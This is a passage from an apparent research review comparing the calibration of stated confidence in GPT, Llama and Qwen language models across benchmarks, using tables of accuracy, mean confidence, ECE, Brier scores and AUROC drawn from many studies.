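Any noise makes $k$ less than 1. The model is then overconfident on questions that are harder than average and underconfident on easier ones. If $\mu$ is 70% and $k$ is 0.5, questions with a 40% chance get an average confidence of 55%, and questions with a 90% chance get 80%. These errors cancel over the whole range of questions, so the model is not overconfident on average, but a researcher who tested it only on hard questions would still find it overconfident.

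In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* (2009), Merkle derived the mathematical conditions for the hard-easy effect and concluded that all types of judges show it in almost all realistic situations. Finding the effect in a model is therefore weak evidence of how well that model judges itself, although the size of the effect can still be informative.

When GPT is compared with Llama and Qwen, the model that answers more questions correctly will tend to have the smaller overconfidence gap, because the test is in effect easier for it. This can happen even if its confidence scores are no more informative than the other models' scores.

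### The other five question sets

GPT-4o's advantage over Llama on LifeEval did not carry over to all the other question sets. Those sets include BoolQ (true-or-false trivia), SciQ (science questions), SAT-EN (reading comprehension), and LSAT-AR (logic puzzles from the US law school admission test). For HaluEval, by contrast, the researchers supplied the answers, about half of them false, and the prompt presented each answer as the model's own and asked only for a confidence.

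Each cell in the table gives mean confidence, then accuracy, in percent.

| Question set | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 93 / 85 | 91 / 79 | 86 / 69 | 83 / 86 |
| SciQ | 92 / 97 | 95 / 95 | 95 / 91 | 83 / 98 |
| SAT-EN | 79 / 93 | 86 / 92 | 86 / 84 | 76 / 98 |
| LSAT-AR | 86 / 36 | 90 / 38 | 89 / 34 | 82 / 97 |
| HaluEval | 76 / 52 | 64 / 52 | 71 / 52 | 54 / 52 |

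On BoolQ, GPT-4o was overconfident by 8 points and the larger Llama model by 12. GPT-4o stated slightly more confidence, so its advantage came entirely from getting more answers right. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o and both Llama models were overconfident by about 50 points or more. The differences between them mean little because only 86 puzzles remained after the researchers removed unusable replies.

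HaluEval is the clearest result against GPT-4o. Every model had the same accuracy, so they differed in overconfidence only because they differed in confidence. GPT-4o was overconfident by 24 points, the larger Llama by 12, and the smaller Llama by 19. However, HaluEval tests confidence in a supplied answer, and a model might treat an answer it had worked out itself differently.

GPT-4o was underconfident on the two easiest sets, SciQ and SAT-EN, and more so than the larger Llama. GPT-4o had the lower ECE on three of the six sets (BoolQ, LSAT-AR and LifeEval), and the larger Llama did on the other three.

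The results for o3 fit less well with the claim that GPT models state extreme confidence. It had the lowest mean confidence of the eleven models on BoolQ, SciQ and HaluEval. On SAT-EN it was right 98% of the time but stated only 76% confidence.

Michael and colleagues put confidence scores of exactly 1 in a separate bin but did not report how many of each model's answers fell into it, so their results don't show which models gave complete certainty most often. Models from companies other than OpenAI had the highest average confidence. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 99.7% on the logic puzzles, and both Gemini models averaged over 99% on BoolQ, where they were right about 85% of the time. Neither OpenAI model averaged more than 93.3% on any set. Even on the logic puzzles, GPT-4o's average confidence was well below the 100 it had given every time in Pawitan and Holmes's test of logical arguments.

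### Gastroenterology questions

A study of medical questions found a larger advantage for GPT models, but their higher accuracy explains most of it. In *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025) gave 48 models 300 multiple-choice questions from a self-assessment exam for specialists and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The exam was behind a paywall, so the models were less likely to have trained on it.

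A model that stated 50% confidence in every answer would have a Brier score of 0.25 whatever its accuracy, and Naderi and colleagues used this score as their baseline for random predictions. Only five entries in their results did better: OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two entries for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus appears twice because the researchers tested it through both Anthropic's website and its API.

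The table shows some of the GPT, Llama and Qwen models in order of accuracy, with confidence converted to percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 81.6% | 91.5% | 9.9 | 0.157 | 0.576 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 88.6% | 14.6 | 0.208 | 0.604 |
| GPT-4 | 66.5% | 90.2% | 23.7 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.7% | 84.6% | 18.9 | 0.260 | 0.563 |
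| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.5% | 83.9% | 22.4 | 0.326 | 0.549 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.2% | 85.1% | 26.9 | 0.313 | 0.538 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 57.0% | 91.0% | 34.0 | 0.364 | 0.583 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.6% | 87.5% | 30.9 | 0.342 | 0.572 |

GPT-4o had a smaller gap between stated confidence and accuracy than any of the Llama or Qwen models, even though it stated more confidence than most of them. Models with similar accuracy make a fairer comparison. GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B were each right about 66% of the time, but GPT-4 was about 5 points more overconfident. GPT-4o mini was 4 points more overconfident than Llama 3.1 70B but 3 points less overconfident than Qwen 2 72B.

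The Brier scores support much the same conclusion. GPT-4o's score was 0.208, and it would have been 0.214 if the model had stated its mean confidence for every answer. Llama 3.3's score was 0.260, and it would have been 0.261 under the same condition. Varying their confidence from question to question therefore improved both models' scores very little. If Llama 3.3 had stated 84.6% confidence every time and been right as often as GPT-4o, its Brier score would have been 0.204, slightly better than GPT-4o's.

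No model reached an AUROC of 0.7. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest, at 0.626, and Llama 3.2 90B reached 0.600, almost the same as GPT-4o. The GPT models in the table tended to rank their answers slightly better than Llama models of similar accuracy, but with only 300 questions, differences of 0.03 or 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

Naderi and colleagues also checked whether confidence fell on questions that human test-takers found difficult. They tested the three models with the best Brier scores, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the three with the worst. Accuracy fell on the harder questions, but confidence stayed about the same in all six models. GPT-4o's confidence was therefore much less sensitive to difficulty on these questions than on LifeEval, possibly because LifeEval states the margin of error in the question, which makes the difficulty easy to see.

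The prompt, which told the models to answer as an expert would, may have raised all the models' confidence. The researchers chose it to maximise GPT-3.5's accuracy on 60 other questions. They also gave the models only the text of each question, although 138 of the 300 originally came with images. Some models often failed to give a usable score, partly because a limit on reply length cut off their reasoning. The researchers left out those that failed on more than half the questions, including a version of GPT-3.5 and Qwen's reasoning model QwQ-32B.

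### Clinical questions in five specialties

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, 2025) found that GPT-4o's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy than Qwen2-7B's was. GPT-4o was right 74% of the time and stated 63% confidence, while Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time and stated 76%.

The 655 questions came from 2023 licensing exams in internal medicine, surgery, psychiatry, paediatrics, and obstetrics and gynaecology. GPT-4 rephrased each one twice, bringing the total to 1,965. Twelve models were prompted to choose an answer and give a confidence for each of the four options, with the confidences adding up to 100%.

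| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | When right | When wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63.4% | 57.3% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8% | 57.7% | 58.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 82.3% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.4% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

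Qwen2-7B is a small model, so differences between it and GPT-4o could reflect size rather than developer. The much larger Qwen2-72B had a mean confidence almost equal to its accuracy, while GPT-4o was underconfident by 11 points and Llama 3 70B by 6. Qwen2-72B therefore had the best average calibration of these seven models.

The two older GPT models behaved more like the small open-weight ones. GPT-3.5 was overconfident by 33 points and Llama 3 8B by 32, with almost the same accuracy. GPT-4's mean confidence was 21 points higher than GPT-4o's, so OpenAI's models did not all share the caution GPT-4o showed here.

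Omar reports that GPT-4o had the largest difference in stated confidence between right and wrong answers, at 5.4 points, but in the detailed results Llama 3 70B's is slightly larger, at 5.9. Both differences are too small to be much use to a doctor deciding which answers to check.

GPT-4o got 74% right in both medical studies, but its mean confidence was 88.6% on the gastroenterology exam, about 15 points too high, and 63.0% in this study, 11 points too low. The two studies used different questions and prompts, and having to divide 100% among four options in this one probably lowered GPT-4o's confidence. Llama 3 70B's mean confidence was also much lower here, at 57% compared with 84% on the exam.

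### The same accuracy with more confidence

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, GPT-4o and a Llama model were equally accurate on a large set of questions, but the Llama model was less overconfident.

The researchers wanted questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and used rules of logic to derive new ones. For example, if one place is in a second and the second is in a third, the first is in the third. GPT-4o turned the results into 10,000 yes-or-no questions beginning "Is it true that". Each model had to reason step by step, choose an answer, list the facts it had used, and estimate the probability that its answer was right.

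| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Spread of confidence (standard deviation) | Correlation with being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | 59 | 4.5 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | 30 | 5.3 | 0.27 |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | 22 | 4.4 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | 23 | 10.2 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | 33 | 7.5 | 0.09 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were equally accurate, but GPT-4o stated 8 points more confidence, so it had a larger gap between confidence and accuracy. o1 was 10 points more accurate than Llama 3.1 but had almost the same gap. These gaps were calculated from unrounded figures. The GPT models' confidence scores also clustered more at the top of the scale than the Llama models'. This supports the claim that GPT models state more extreme confidence, although Llama 3.2 had the same mean confidence as GPT-4o.

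GPT-3.5's 59-point gap is less informative than it looks because the model scored 35% on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing should give about 50%. This suggests that the model gave one answer too often or that there was a problem with the questions.

The researchers also estimated how steeply accuracy rose with confidence. The ideal slope is 1. It was 2.57 for GPT-4o and 1.46 for Llama 3.1, meaning that when GPT-4o's confidence fell by 10 points, its accuracy fell by about 26. The researchers read the steeper slope as a stronger Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know little about a subject to overestimate how much they know. But the slope also depends on how widely a model spreads its scores:

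$$\text{slope} = r\,\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_p}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between confidence and being right, $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of the outcomes and $\sigma_p$ is that of the confidence scores. The two models had almost the same $r$ and accuracy, so the difference in slope comes almost entirely from $\sigma_p$. GPT-4o's scores covered about half the range of Llama 3.1's. They separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as Llama's did, but a user would have to treat a drop from 95 to 85 as a much more serious warning with GPT-4o.

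People judged their own accuracy far better on this test. On a subset of 2,000 questions, 545 participants were right 66% of the time and stated 70% confidence on average, whereas GPT-4o was right 68% of the time and stated 94%. In a further experiment, seeing the models' answers made people more overconfident.

The models may have better information about their own errors than these low correlations suggest. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including GPT-5.2 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and several Qwen 3 models, to rate each task they had just done on several scales. For most models, ratings of effort or of their own ability separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. On standard tasks, the best rating raised AUROC by an average of 0.10 for the closed models and 0.08 for the open-weight ones. On hard tasks, the gains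 were 0.07 and 0.09. The gains were about as large for open-weight models as for closed ones, though picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates them somewhat.

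## Near-maximum confidence in Llama and Qwen models

Several studies from 2026 found that Llama and Qwen models, like GPT models, give most of their answers confidence scores near the top of the scale. Neither Llama nor Qwen is consistently more overconfident than the other, and overconfidence usually differs more between small and large models than between the two families.

### Small models on trivia questions

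In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on 524 TriviaQA questions. The models were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Google's Gemma 2 9B, and a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Cacioli prompted the models to state their confidence after each answer as a percentage from 0 to 100, with no further guidance.

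On average, 91.7% of the readable confidence scores were 95 or higher. Six of the seven models gave such scores more than 87% of the time, and the seventh did so 72% of the time. Most models got between 59% and 76% of the questions right, so they must have given near-maximum scores to many wrong answers.

Cacioli argued that researchers should check whether a model's scores are usable at all before measuring their calibration. Psychologists do something similar with personality questionnaires, where they look for signs that a person answered carelessly before they interpret the results. The screen works like this:

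1. The researcher labels each score "high" if it is 50 or more and "low" otherwise.
2. The model fails if it used fewer than three different scores, or if more than 95% of its labels are the same.
3. If it gets past that check, it can still fail because at least 95% of its wrong answers have high scores, because at least half of its right answers have low scores, or because low scores are more common among right answers than wrong ones. Further conditions guard against failing a model by chance.

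Cacioli predicted in a preregistration that at least four of the seven models would fail, and all seven failed at step 2. In more than 500 answers, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 never gave a score below 50.

The cut-off of 50 makes this a demanding test. A model that gave 95 to every right answer and 60 to every wrong one would fail it despite having an AUROC of 1. The seven models' AUROCs ranged from 0.527 for Qwen2.5 3B to 0.683 for Llama 3.1 8B, so their scores did distinguish slightly between right and wrong answers. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 both had AUROCs above 0.5, so Cacioli's description of their output as a constant is true only of the high and low labels.

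The scores would still have little practical use. Suppose a model gets 35 of 100 questions wrong and gives only 10 answers a score below 95. Even if all 10 are wrong, the other 25 errors have near-maximum scores.

The results also depend on the set-up. Cacioli tried only one prompt for numerical confidence, a very short one. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so a model that was 60% likely to write "95" and 40% likely to write something lower would write "95" every time. Longer prompts, random sampling, larger models or other kinds of question might have produced more varied scores.

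A second prompt replaced the percentages with ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", but five of the seven models then answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. The models had to rate "the answer above" before they had given one, so they may have produced a category instead of an answer. This leaves open whether verbal categories would work better than percentages.

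The models may also have had better information than their scores conveyed. When Cacioli averaged the seven models' scores for each question, the averages correlated fairly well with the question's difficulty (0.50). *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) examined the internal activity of three models, including Qwen 2.5 7B, and found evidence that they automatically assess an answer as they produce it. That assessment contained information missing from the token probabilities. A model could therefore have a useful internal estimate and still write 95 or 100 almost every time.

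### Questions about tables

Cacioli did not test a GPT model. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026) compared two GPT models with a much larger Llama on questions about Wikipedia tables. The prompt asked for an answer, then a confidence from 0 to 100, then a brief explanation.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap (points) | "Saturation" | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
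| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 99.5% | 23.4 | not reported | 0.522 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 98.5% | 29.2 | 96.2% | 0.543 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0% | 98.5% | 29.6 | 97.5% | 0.523 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.6% | 95.5% | 29.9 | 67.2% | 0.664 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 88.9% | 23.5 | 78.4% | 0.812 |

Llama's saturation rate was much higher than GPT-4o mini's (97.5% against 67.2%), but GPT-4o was saturated too. Voss doesn't say what score counts as saturated and gives no rate for GPT-4o, but reports that it had the highest mean confidence of all the models, only 0.5 points below the maximum. At least 90% of its scores must have been above 95, because a score of 95 or less is at least 5 points below the maximum, and if more than 10% had been that low, the mean would have been lower.

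GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 gave about equally extreme confidence scores, which were almost equally useless for finding errors. GPT-4o had the smaller overconfidence gap because it got more answers right. GPT-4o differed more from the other GPT model than from Llama 3.3.

Gemini's results show why a saturation figure should be read alongside other measures. Gemini had a higher share of saturated scores than GPT-4o mini but a lower mean, so its remaining scores must have been much lower. Those low scores fell mostly on wrong answers, which gave it by far the best AUROC.

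The figures for GPT-4o may be less precise than the others. Voss lists 2,000 questions for every model, but a breakdown of how the answers were marked covers only 495 for GPT-4o, compared with nearly 2,000 for each of the others.

Voss also used TableBench, a harder set of 836 questions about tables. GPT-4o got 36% of them right and Llama 3.3 got 33%. Their ECEs were almost the same, at 0.594 and 0.586, but their AUROCs rose to 0.723 and 0.697. Llama's confidence scores thus went from nearly worthless to moderately informative when the questions changed.

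Voss also measured Llama's and GPT-4o's uncertainty by giving them each Wikipedia table in four formats (Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV) and using the share of matching answers as the confidence. This raised Llama's AUROC from 0.523 to 0.737 and GPT-4o's from 0.522 to 0.782, but required running every question four times.

That study included no Qwen model. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, but it measured how well a model predicts its chance of solving a question, rather than whether one particular answer is right. The OpenAI model had the lower ECE on all seven sets of questions. The difference was small on GSM8K (0.012 against 0.018) and large on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students (0.109 against 0.521). The OpenAI model is more than twice the size, so this is weak evidence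 about the two companies' training, but it does count against the idea that OpenAI's methods always produce worse stated confidence.

### Hard questions and unreadable replies

Small Llama and Qwen models can be overconfident by 60 points or more when the questions are hard enough. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five instruction-tuned models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. After each answer, they asked the model for its confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1, and in a separate run as a percentage.

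| Model | Accuracy | Gap, decimal prompt (points) | Gap, percentage prompt (points) | ECE of token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 60.0 | 31.6 | 0.085 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 60.8 | 70.0 | 0.192 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.9% | 67.3 | 64.8 | 0.315 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 70.7 | 70.2 | 0.125 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 78.4 | 77.0 | 0.497 |

With the decimal prompt, Llama's mean confidence was roughly 83% and Qwen's roughly 93%, although both were right only about a quarter of the time. Llama's token probabilities were much better calibrated than its stated confidence. On the study's four easier question sets, stated confidence was often calibrated about as well as token probability, or better.

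Switching to the percentage prompt seems to have nearly halved Llama's gap, from 60.0 to 31.6 points, but missing scores make that result doubtful. Karmakar and Chatterjee worded the MMLU-Pro questions in several ways and left out any wording for which fewer than 80% of a model's replies contained a readable score. Only one of three wordings passed for Llama with the percentage prompt, so the 31.6 points come from that wording alone, while the 60.0 points are an average over three.

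Mistral is an extreme example of this problem. When it labelled film reviews as positive or negative, it gave a readable confidence in only 0.2% of replies to one wording of the task, compared with 94% to 99% for the other wordings. An average over all the wordings would look fairly normal even though it included almost no data from one of them.

The prompt can also change the overconfidence gap by changing accuracy. When the researchers moved the instructions away from the text in a news-sorting task, Llama's accuracy fell from 75% to 28% and Qwen's from 89% to 66%. If their confidence stayed the same, Llama's gap grew by 47 points and Qwen's by 23.

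Larger Llama models can be far more confident than they are accurate, too. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, tested Llama 3.1 70B on 3,000 factual questions with one correct answer each. It was right 48.0% of the time and stated an average confidence of 94.8%. On similar questions with six correct answers, such as naming any one of several prize-winners, its accuracy rose to 61.7% but its average confidence fell to 92.3%.

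Wang and colleagues also asked for confidence separately, showing Llama its own answer in a second prompt and asking only how likely it was to be correct. On the questions with one answer, average confidence dropped from 94.8% to 63.6%, which cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 47 points to 16. This model's near-maximum confidence therefore depended on how it was asked, as GPT-4o's did in the studies that changed how they asked.

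### Stated confidence and token probability

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of these families. It covered 30 models, ten each from Llama, Mistral and Qwen, on ten tasks. Eight were classification tasks, including MMLU and judging whether sentences are grammatical. In the other two, including TriviaQA, the models answered in their own words.

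The researchers asked for a confidence from 0 to 10. For the classification tasks, they compared it with the probability the model gave to its chosen option $k$, out of $K$ options:

$$c_{\text{option}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the raw score the model computes for option $j$ before converting the scores into probabilities. The average correlation between this probability and stated confidence was only 0.135, so differences in one measure account for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

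Saturation explains part of the low correlation. If a model gives nearly every answer a 9 or a 10, its stated confidence can't track its token probability. Instruction-tuned models often had token probabilities close to 1 as well, which left even less variation to compare. A low correlation doesn't show which measure is wrong, since token probabilities can also be badly calibrated.

The ECE of stated confidence averaged 0.287 for instruction-tuned models and 0.191 for base models, the raw text predictors that developers tune to follow instructions. This fits other evidence that instruction tuning raises confidence, but the prompts also differed. The base models saw two worked examples with middling confidence scores (5 and 6, or 4 and 5), while the instruction-tuned models saw at most one sample score, a 2. Zhang and colleagues found that such examples affect the scores models give, so the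 prompts may account for some of the difference.

Irrelevant remarks placed before the task also raised confidence in a test of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Average confidence rose from 8.43 to 8.81 after praise, 8.61 after criticism and 8.65 after nonsense such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy". In all three cases, the correlation between confidence and token probability fell.

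### Family and size

Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen's stated confidence was better calibrated than Llama's, with an expected calibration error of 0.186, compared with 0.219 for Mistral and 0.261 for Llama. Qwen's stated confidence also correlated more strongly with its token probability, at 0.180 against Llama's 0.081. However, they compared only base models, and most people use instruction-tuned ones.

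Newer versions were not always better. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, the correlation fell from 0.340 to 0.218 and the ECE barely changed. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the correlation rose from 0.057 to 0.126, but the ECE also rose, from 0.197 to 0.234, though this could be due to chance. The correlation moved in the same direction as the spread of the models' scores. On the ten-point scale, the standard deviation fell from 1.23 to 0.71 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen models and rose from 1.16 to 1.32 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama models.

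The researchers then ran regressions to find what best predicted the agreement between stated confidence and token probability. The average and spread of the scores generally mattered more than model family, version or size. Family could still matter, because if Alibaba's training leads Qwen to spread its scores more widely, a regression that holds the spread constant will hide that effect. The regressions are also weak evidence about overconfidence, since they predict agreement with token probability rather than whether the answers are correct.

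*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison of size and family. Shen used a single prompt for eleven instruction-tuned models. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The correct option always came first in the TruthfulQA data, so Shen shuffled the options before testing. The table shows the Qwen and Llama models, ordered by accuracy on ARC.

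| Model | ARC: accuracy | ECE | TruthfulQA: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 24.8% | 0.539 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 22.4% | 0.631 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5% | 0.240 | 41.6% | 0.425 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 42.9% | 0.412 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 59.0% | 0.389 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 50.7% | 0.401 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 69.2% | 0.211 |
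| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 78.5% | 0.129 |

The median confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets of questions. Shen concluded that larger models are better calibrated because accuracy rises with model size, bringing it closer to confidence, which hardly changes. On TruthfulQA, the largest Qwen model's accuracy was 56 percentage points higher than the smallest's, and its ECE was 0.50 lower.

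At a similar size, Qwen usually had the lower ECE, and this too was largely because it was more accurate. Qwen2.5 7B answered 69% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 51%. A model's average confidence can exceed its accuracy by no more than its ECE, so neither model can have averaged more than about 91% confidence. Both probably averaged close to that limit, and so were about equally confident, because when the ECE is this large, nearly all of it is likely to come from overconfidence.

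Qwen's advantage mostly disappears when models of similar accuracy are compared. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B had nearly the same accuracy and ECE on both sets. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B were equally accurate on ARC, but Llama had the lower ECE. Llama 3.2 3B was also less overconfident than Qwen2.5 7B in Karmakar and Chatterjee's decimal test, where the two models had similar accuracy.

Some larger models reverse the order. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports MMLU results for instruction-tuned models prompted with plain text instead of a chat format. Qwen3 30B had a higher ECE than Llama 3.1 70B with all three ways of asking for confidence (0.234 against 0.074, 0.584 against 0.214, and 0.457 against 0.315). The Llama model was more than twice the size of the Qwen model.

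Size therefore predicts how overconfident a Llama or Qwen model will be better than family does, mainly because larger models get more answers right. It is less reliable for predicting whether the confidence scores help find errors. In Shen's tests, AUROC rose from about 0.5 for the smallest Qwen model to between 0.63 and 0.66 for the largest. But on Wang and colleagues' questions with one correct answer, it rose from 0.583 for Qwen2.5 7B to 0.691 for the 14B model, then fell to 0.628 for the 32B one.

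## Results on MMLU, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K

No study appears to have measured the stated confidence of GPT, Llama and Qwen models on all four benchmarks and a summarisation task. Omar and Naderi and colleagues tested all three families, but only on medical questions. The closest study to a direct comparison on a general benchmark covers only MMLU-Pro. For the other benchmarks, the comparison has to rely on separate studies with different models, prompts and scoring rules.

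Most of these studies report accuracy and ECE but not mean confidence. Mean confidence can be no higher than the sum of accuracy and ECE, and it is usually close to that sum when ECE is large. This helps show whether a model's ECE is high because it states more confidence than other models or because it gets more answers wrong.

### MMLU-Pro

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. The prompt asked for a short step-by-step analysis, an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told the model to hedge its wording if it was unsure. The researchers then took three measures of confidence from the same reply:

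- The stated number.
- The token probability, averaged over the whole reply. This includes the analysis, so it partly measures how predictable the model's prose was.
- The wording. Llama 4 Maverick read the reply with the number removed and rated how certain it sounded, from 0 to 1.

The table shows some of the GPT, Llama and Qwen models in order of accuracy. The Qwen models answered without their reasoning mode.

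| Model | Accuracy | ECE: number | ECE: wording | ECE: token probability | AUROC: number | Ceiling on mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.074 | 0.748 | 97% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.7% | 0.131 | 0.122 | 0.158 | 0.727 | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 72.8% | 0.193 | 0.188 | 0.190 | 0.727 | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 72.6% | 0.208 | 0.194 | 0.125 | 0.706 | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.2% | 0.165 | 0.183 | 0.153 | 0.712 | 89% |
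| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0% | 0.282 | 0.253 | 0.215 | 0.638 | 89% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1% | 0.286 | 0.274 | 0.240 | 0.740 | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.7% | 0.320 | 0.299 | 0.363 | 0.712 | 91% |

Among the three models with about 73% accuracy, GPT-4o had the highest ECE for its stated confidence and Llama 3.1 405B the lowest. GPT-4.1 also had a higher ECE than Llama 4 Maverick, which was almost equally accurate. Accuracy can't explain these differences, so the GPT models probably stated about 5 points more confidence in each case. This supports the claim that GPT models are more overconfident, but the effect is small and disappears among the less accurate models, where GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B had nearly the same ECE and Qwen3 8B had a higher one.

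GPT-4o mini's scores also separated right answers from wrong ones much better than Llama 3.1 70B's did, with an AUROC of 0.740 against 0.638. The larger models' AUROCs were all within about 0.04 of one another.

GPT-4.1 was better calibrated when confidence was measured by token probability. Its ECE was 0.074, less than half the ECE for its stated confidence and one of the lowest in the study. (The paper's text describes GPT-4.1's token probabilities as poorly calibrated, but its full results contradict this.) A GPT model can therefore be fairly overconfident in what it states while the token probabilities from the same reply are close to its accuracy.

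Tao and colleagues recommend wording over the other two measures because it had the lowest ECE and the highest AUROC on average across the 80 models. For the large models in the table, however, wording did about as well as the stated number. Part of wording's high average AUROC comes from very small models that failed to follow the instructions. The judge gave their muddled replies low confidence, and those replies were often wrong. As a result, Qwen3 0.6B, which got only 25% of the questions right, had an AUROC of 0.763 for wording, higher than GPT-4o's 0.728.

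Tao and colleagues dropped every reply from which their software couldn't extract both an answer and a confidence, about 17% on average. This matters most for the reasoning models, which often reached the length limit before answering. Qwen3 235B had an ECE of only 0.025 with its reasoning mode on, down from 0.193 with it off. They take this as evidence that good calibration doesn't depend on high accuracy, because they put the model's accuracy in this mode at 67%, but their full results give it as 88.0%.

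The two accuracy figures lead to opposite conclusions. If accuracy was 88%, mean confidence was at most about 91% with reasoning and 92% without, so the model may have become better calibrated only by getting more answers right. If accuracy was 67%, the model must have lowered its mean confidence to 70% or less. The figures may differ because the lower one counts missing replies as wrong. In that case, about a quarter of the replies were missing, probably more of them on hard questions, so the ECE of 0.025 describes an easier set of questions than the other models answered.

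OpenAI's reasoning models did not do as well. o3-mini had an accuracy of 79.7% and an ECE of 0.161, about the same as the much smaller Qwen3 4B with reasoning (76.6% and 0.165).

The evidence on the original MMLU is more limited. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o had a lower ECE than Llama 3 on science questions, but it was also more accurate.

### TriviaQA with and without answer options

Chhikara (*Mind the Confidence Gap*, 2025) gave nine models 1,000 TriviaQA questions in two forms. In one, the model answered in its own words, and in the other it chose from four options, three of them plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini also graded the answers.

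| Model | Own words: accuracy | ECE | Four options: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.4% | 0.025 | 95.4% | 0.048 |
| GPT-4o | 89.7% | 0.071 | 95.6% | 0.083 |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.9% | 0.070 | 91.4% | 0.026 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.1% | 0.104 | 87.8% | 0.065 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 0.141 | 86.9% | 0.079 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.5% | 0.153 | 81.4% | 0.101 |
| QwQ-32B (Qwen) | 75.0% | 0.158 | 88.1% | 0.042 |
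| Llama 3 8B | 67.4% | 0.221 | 78.9% | 0.113 |

Chhikara concluded that the GPT-4 models combine high accuracy with low ECE. When the models answered in their own words, the low ECE was largely a result of the high accuracy. The upper limit on mean confidence was between 89% and 94% for eight of the nine models, including Google's Gemma 2. These models were therefore about equally confident, and those that got more answers right had lower ECE. GPT had no advantage where accuracy was similar. GPT-4o mini had a higher ECE than Llama 3 70B, and Llama 3.1 8B and QwQ-32B were practically tied.

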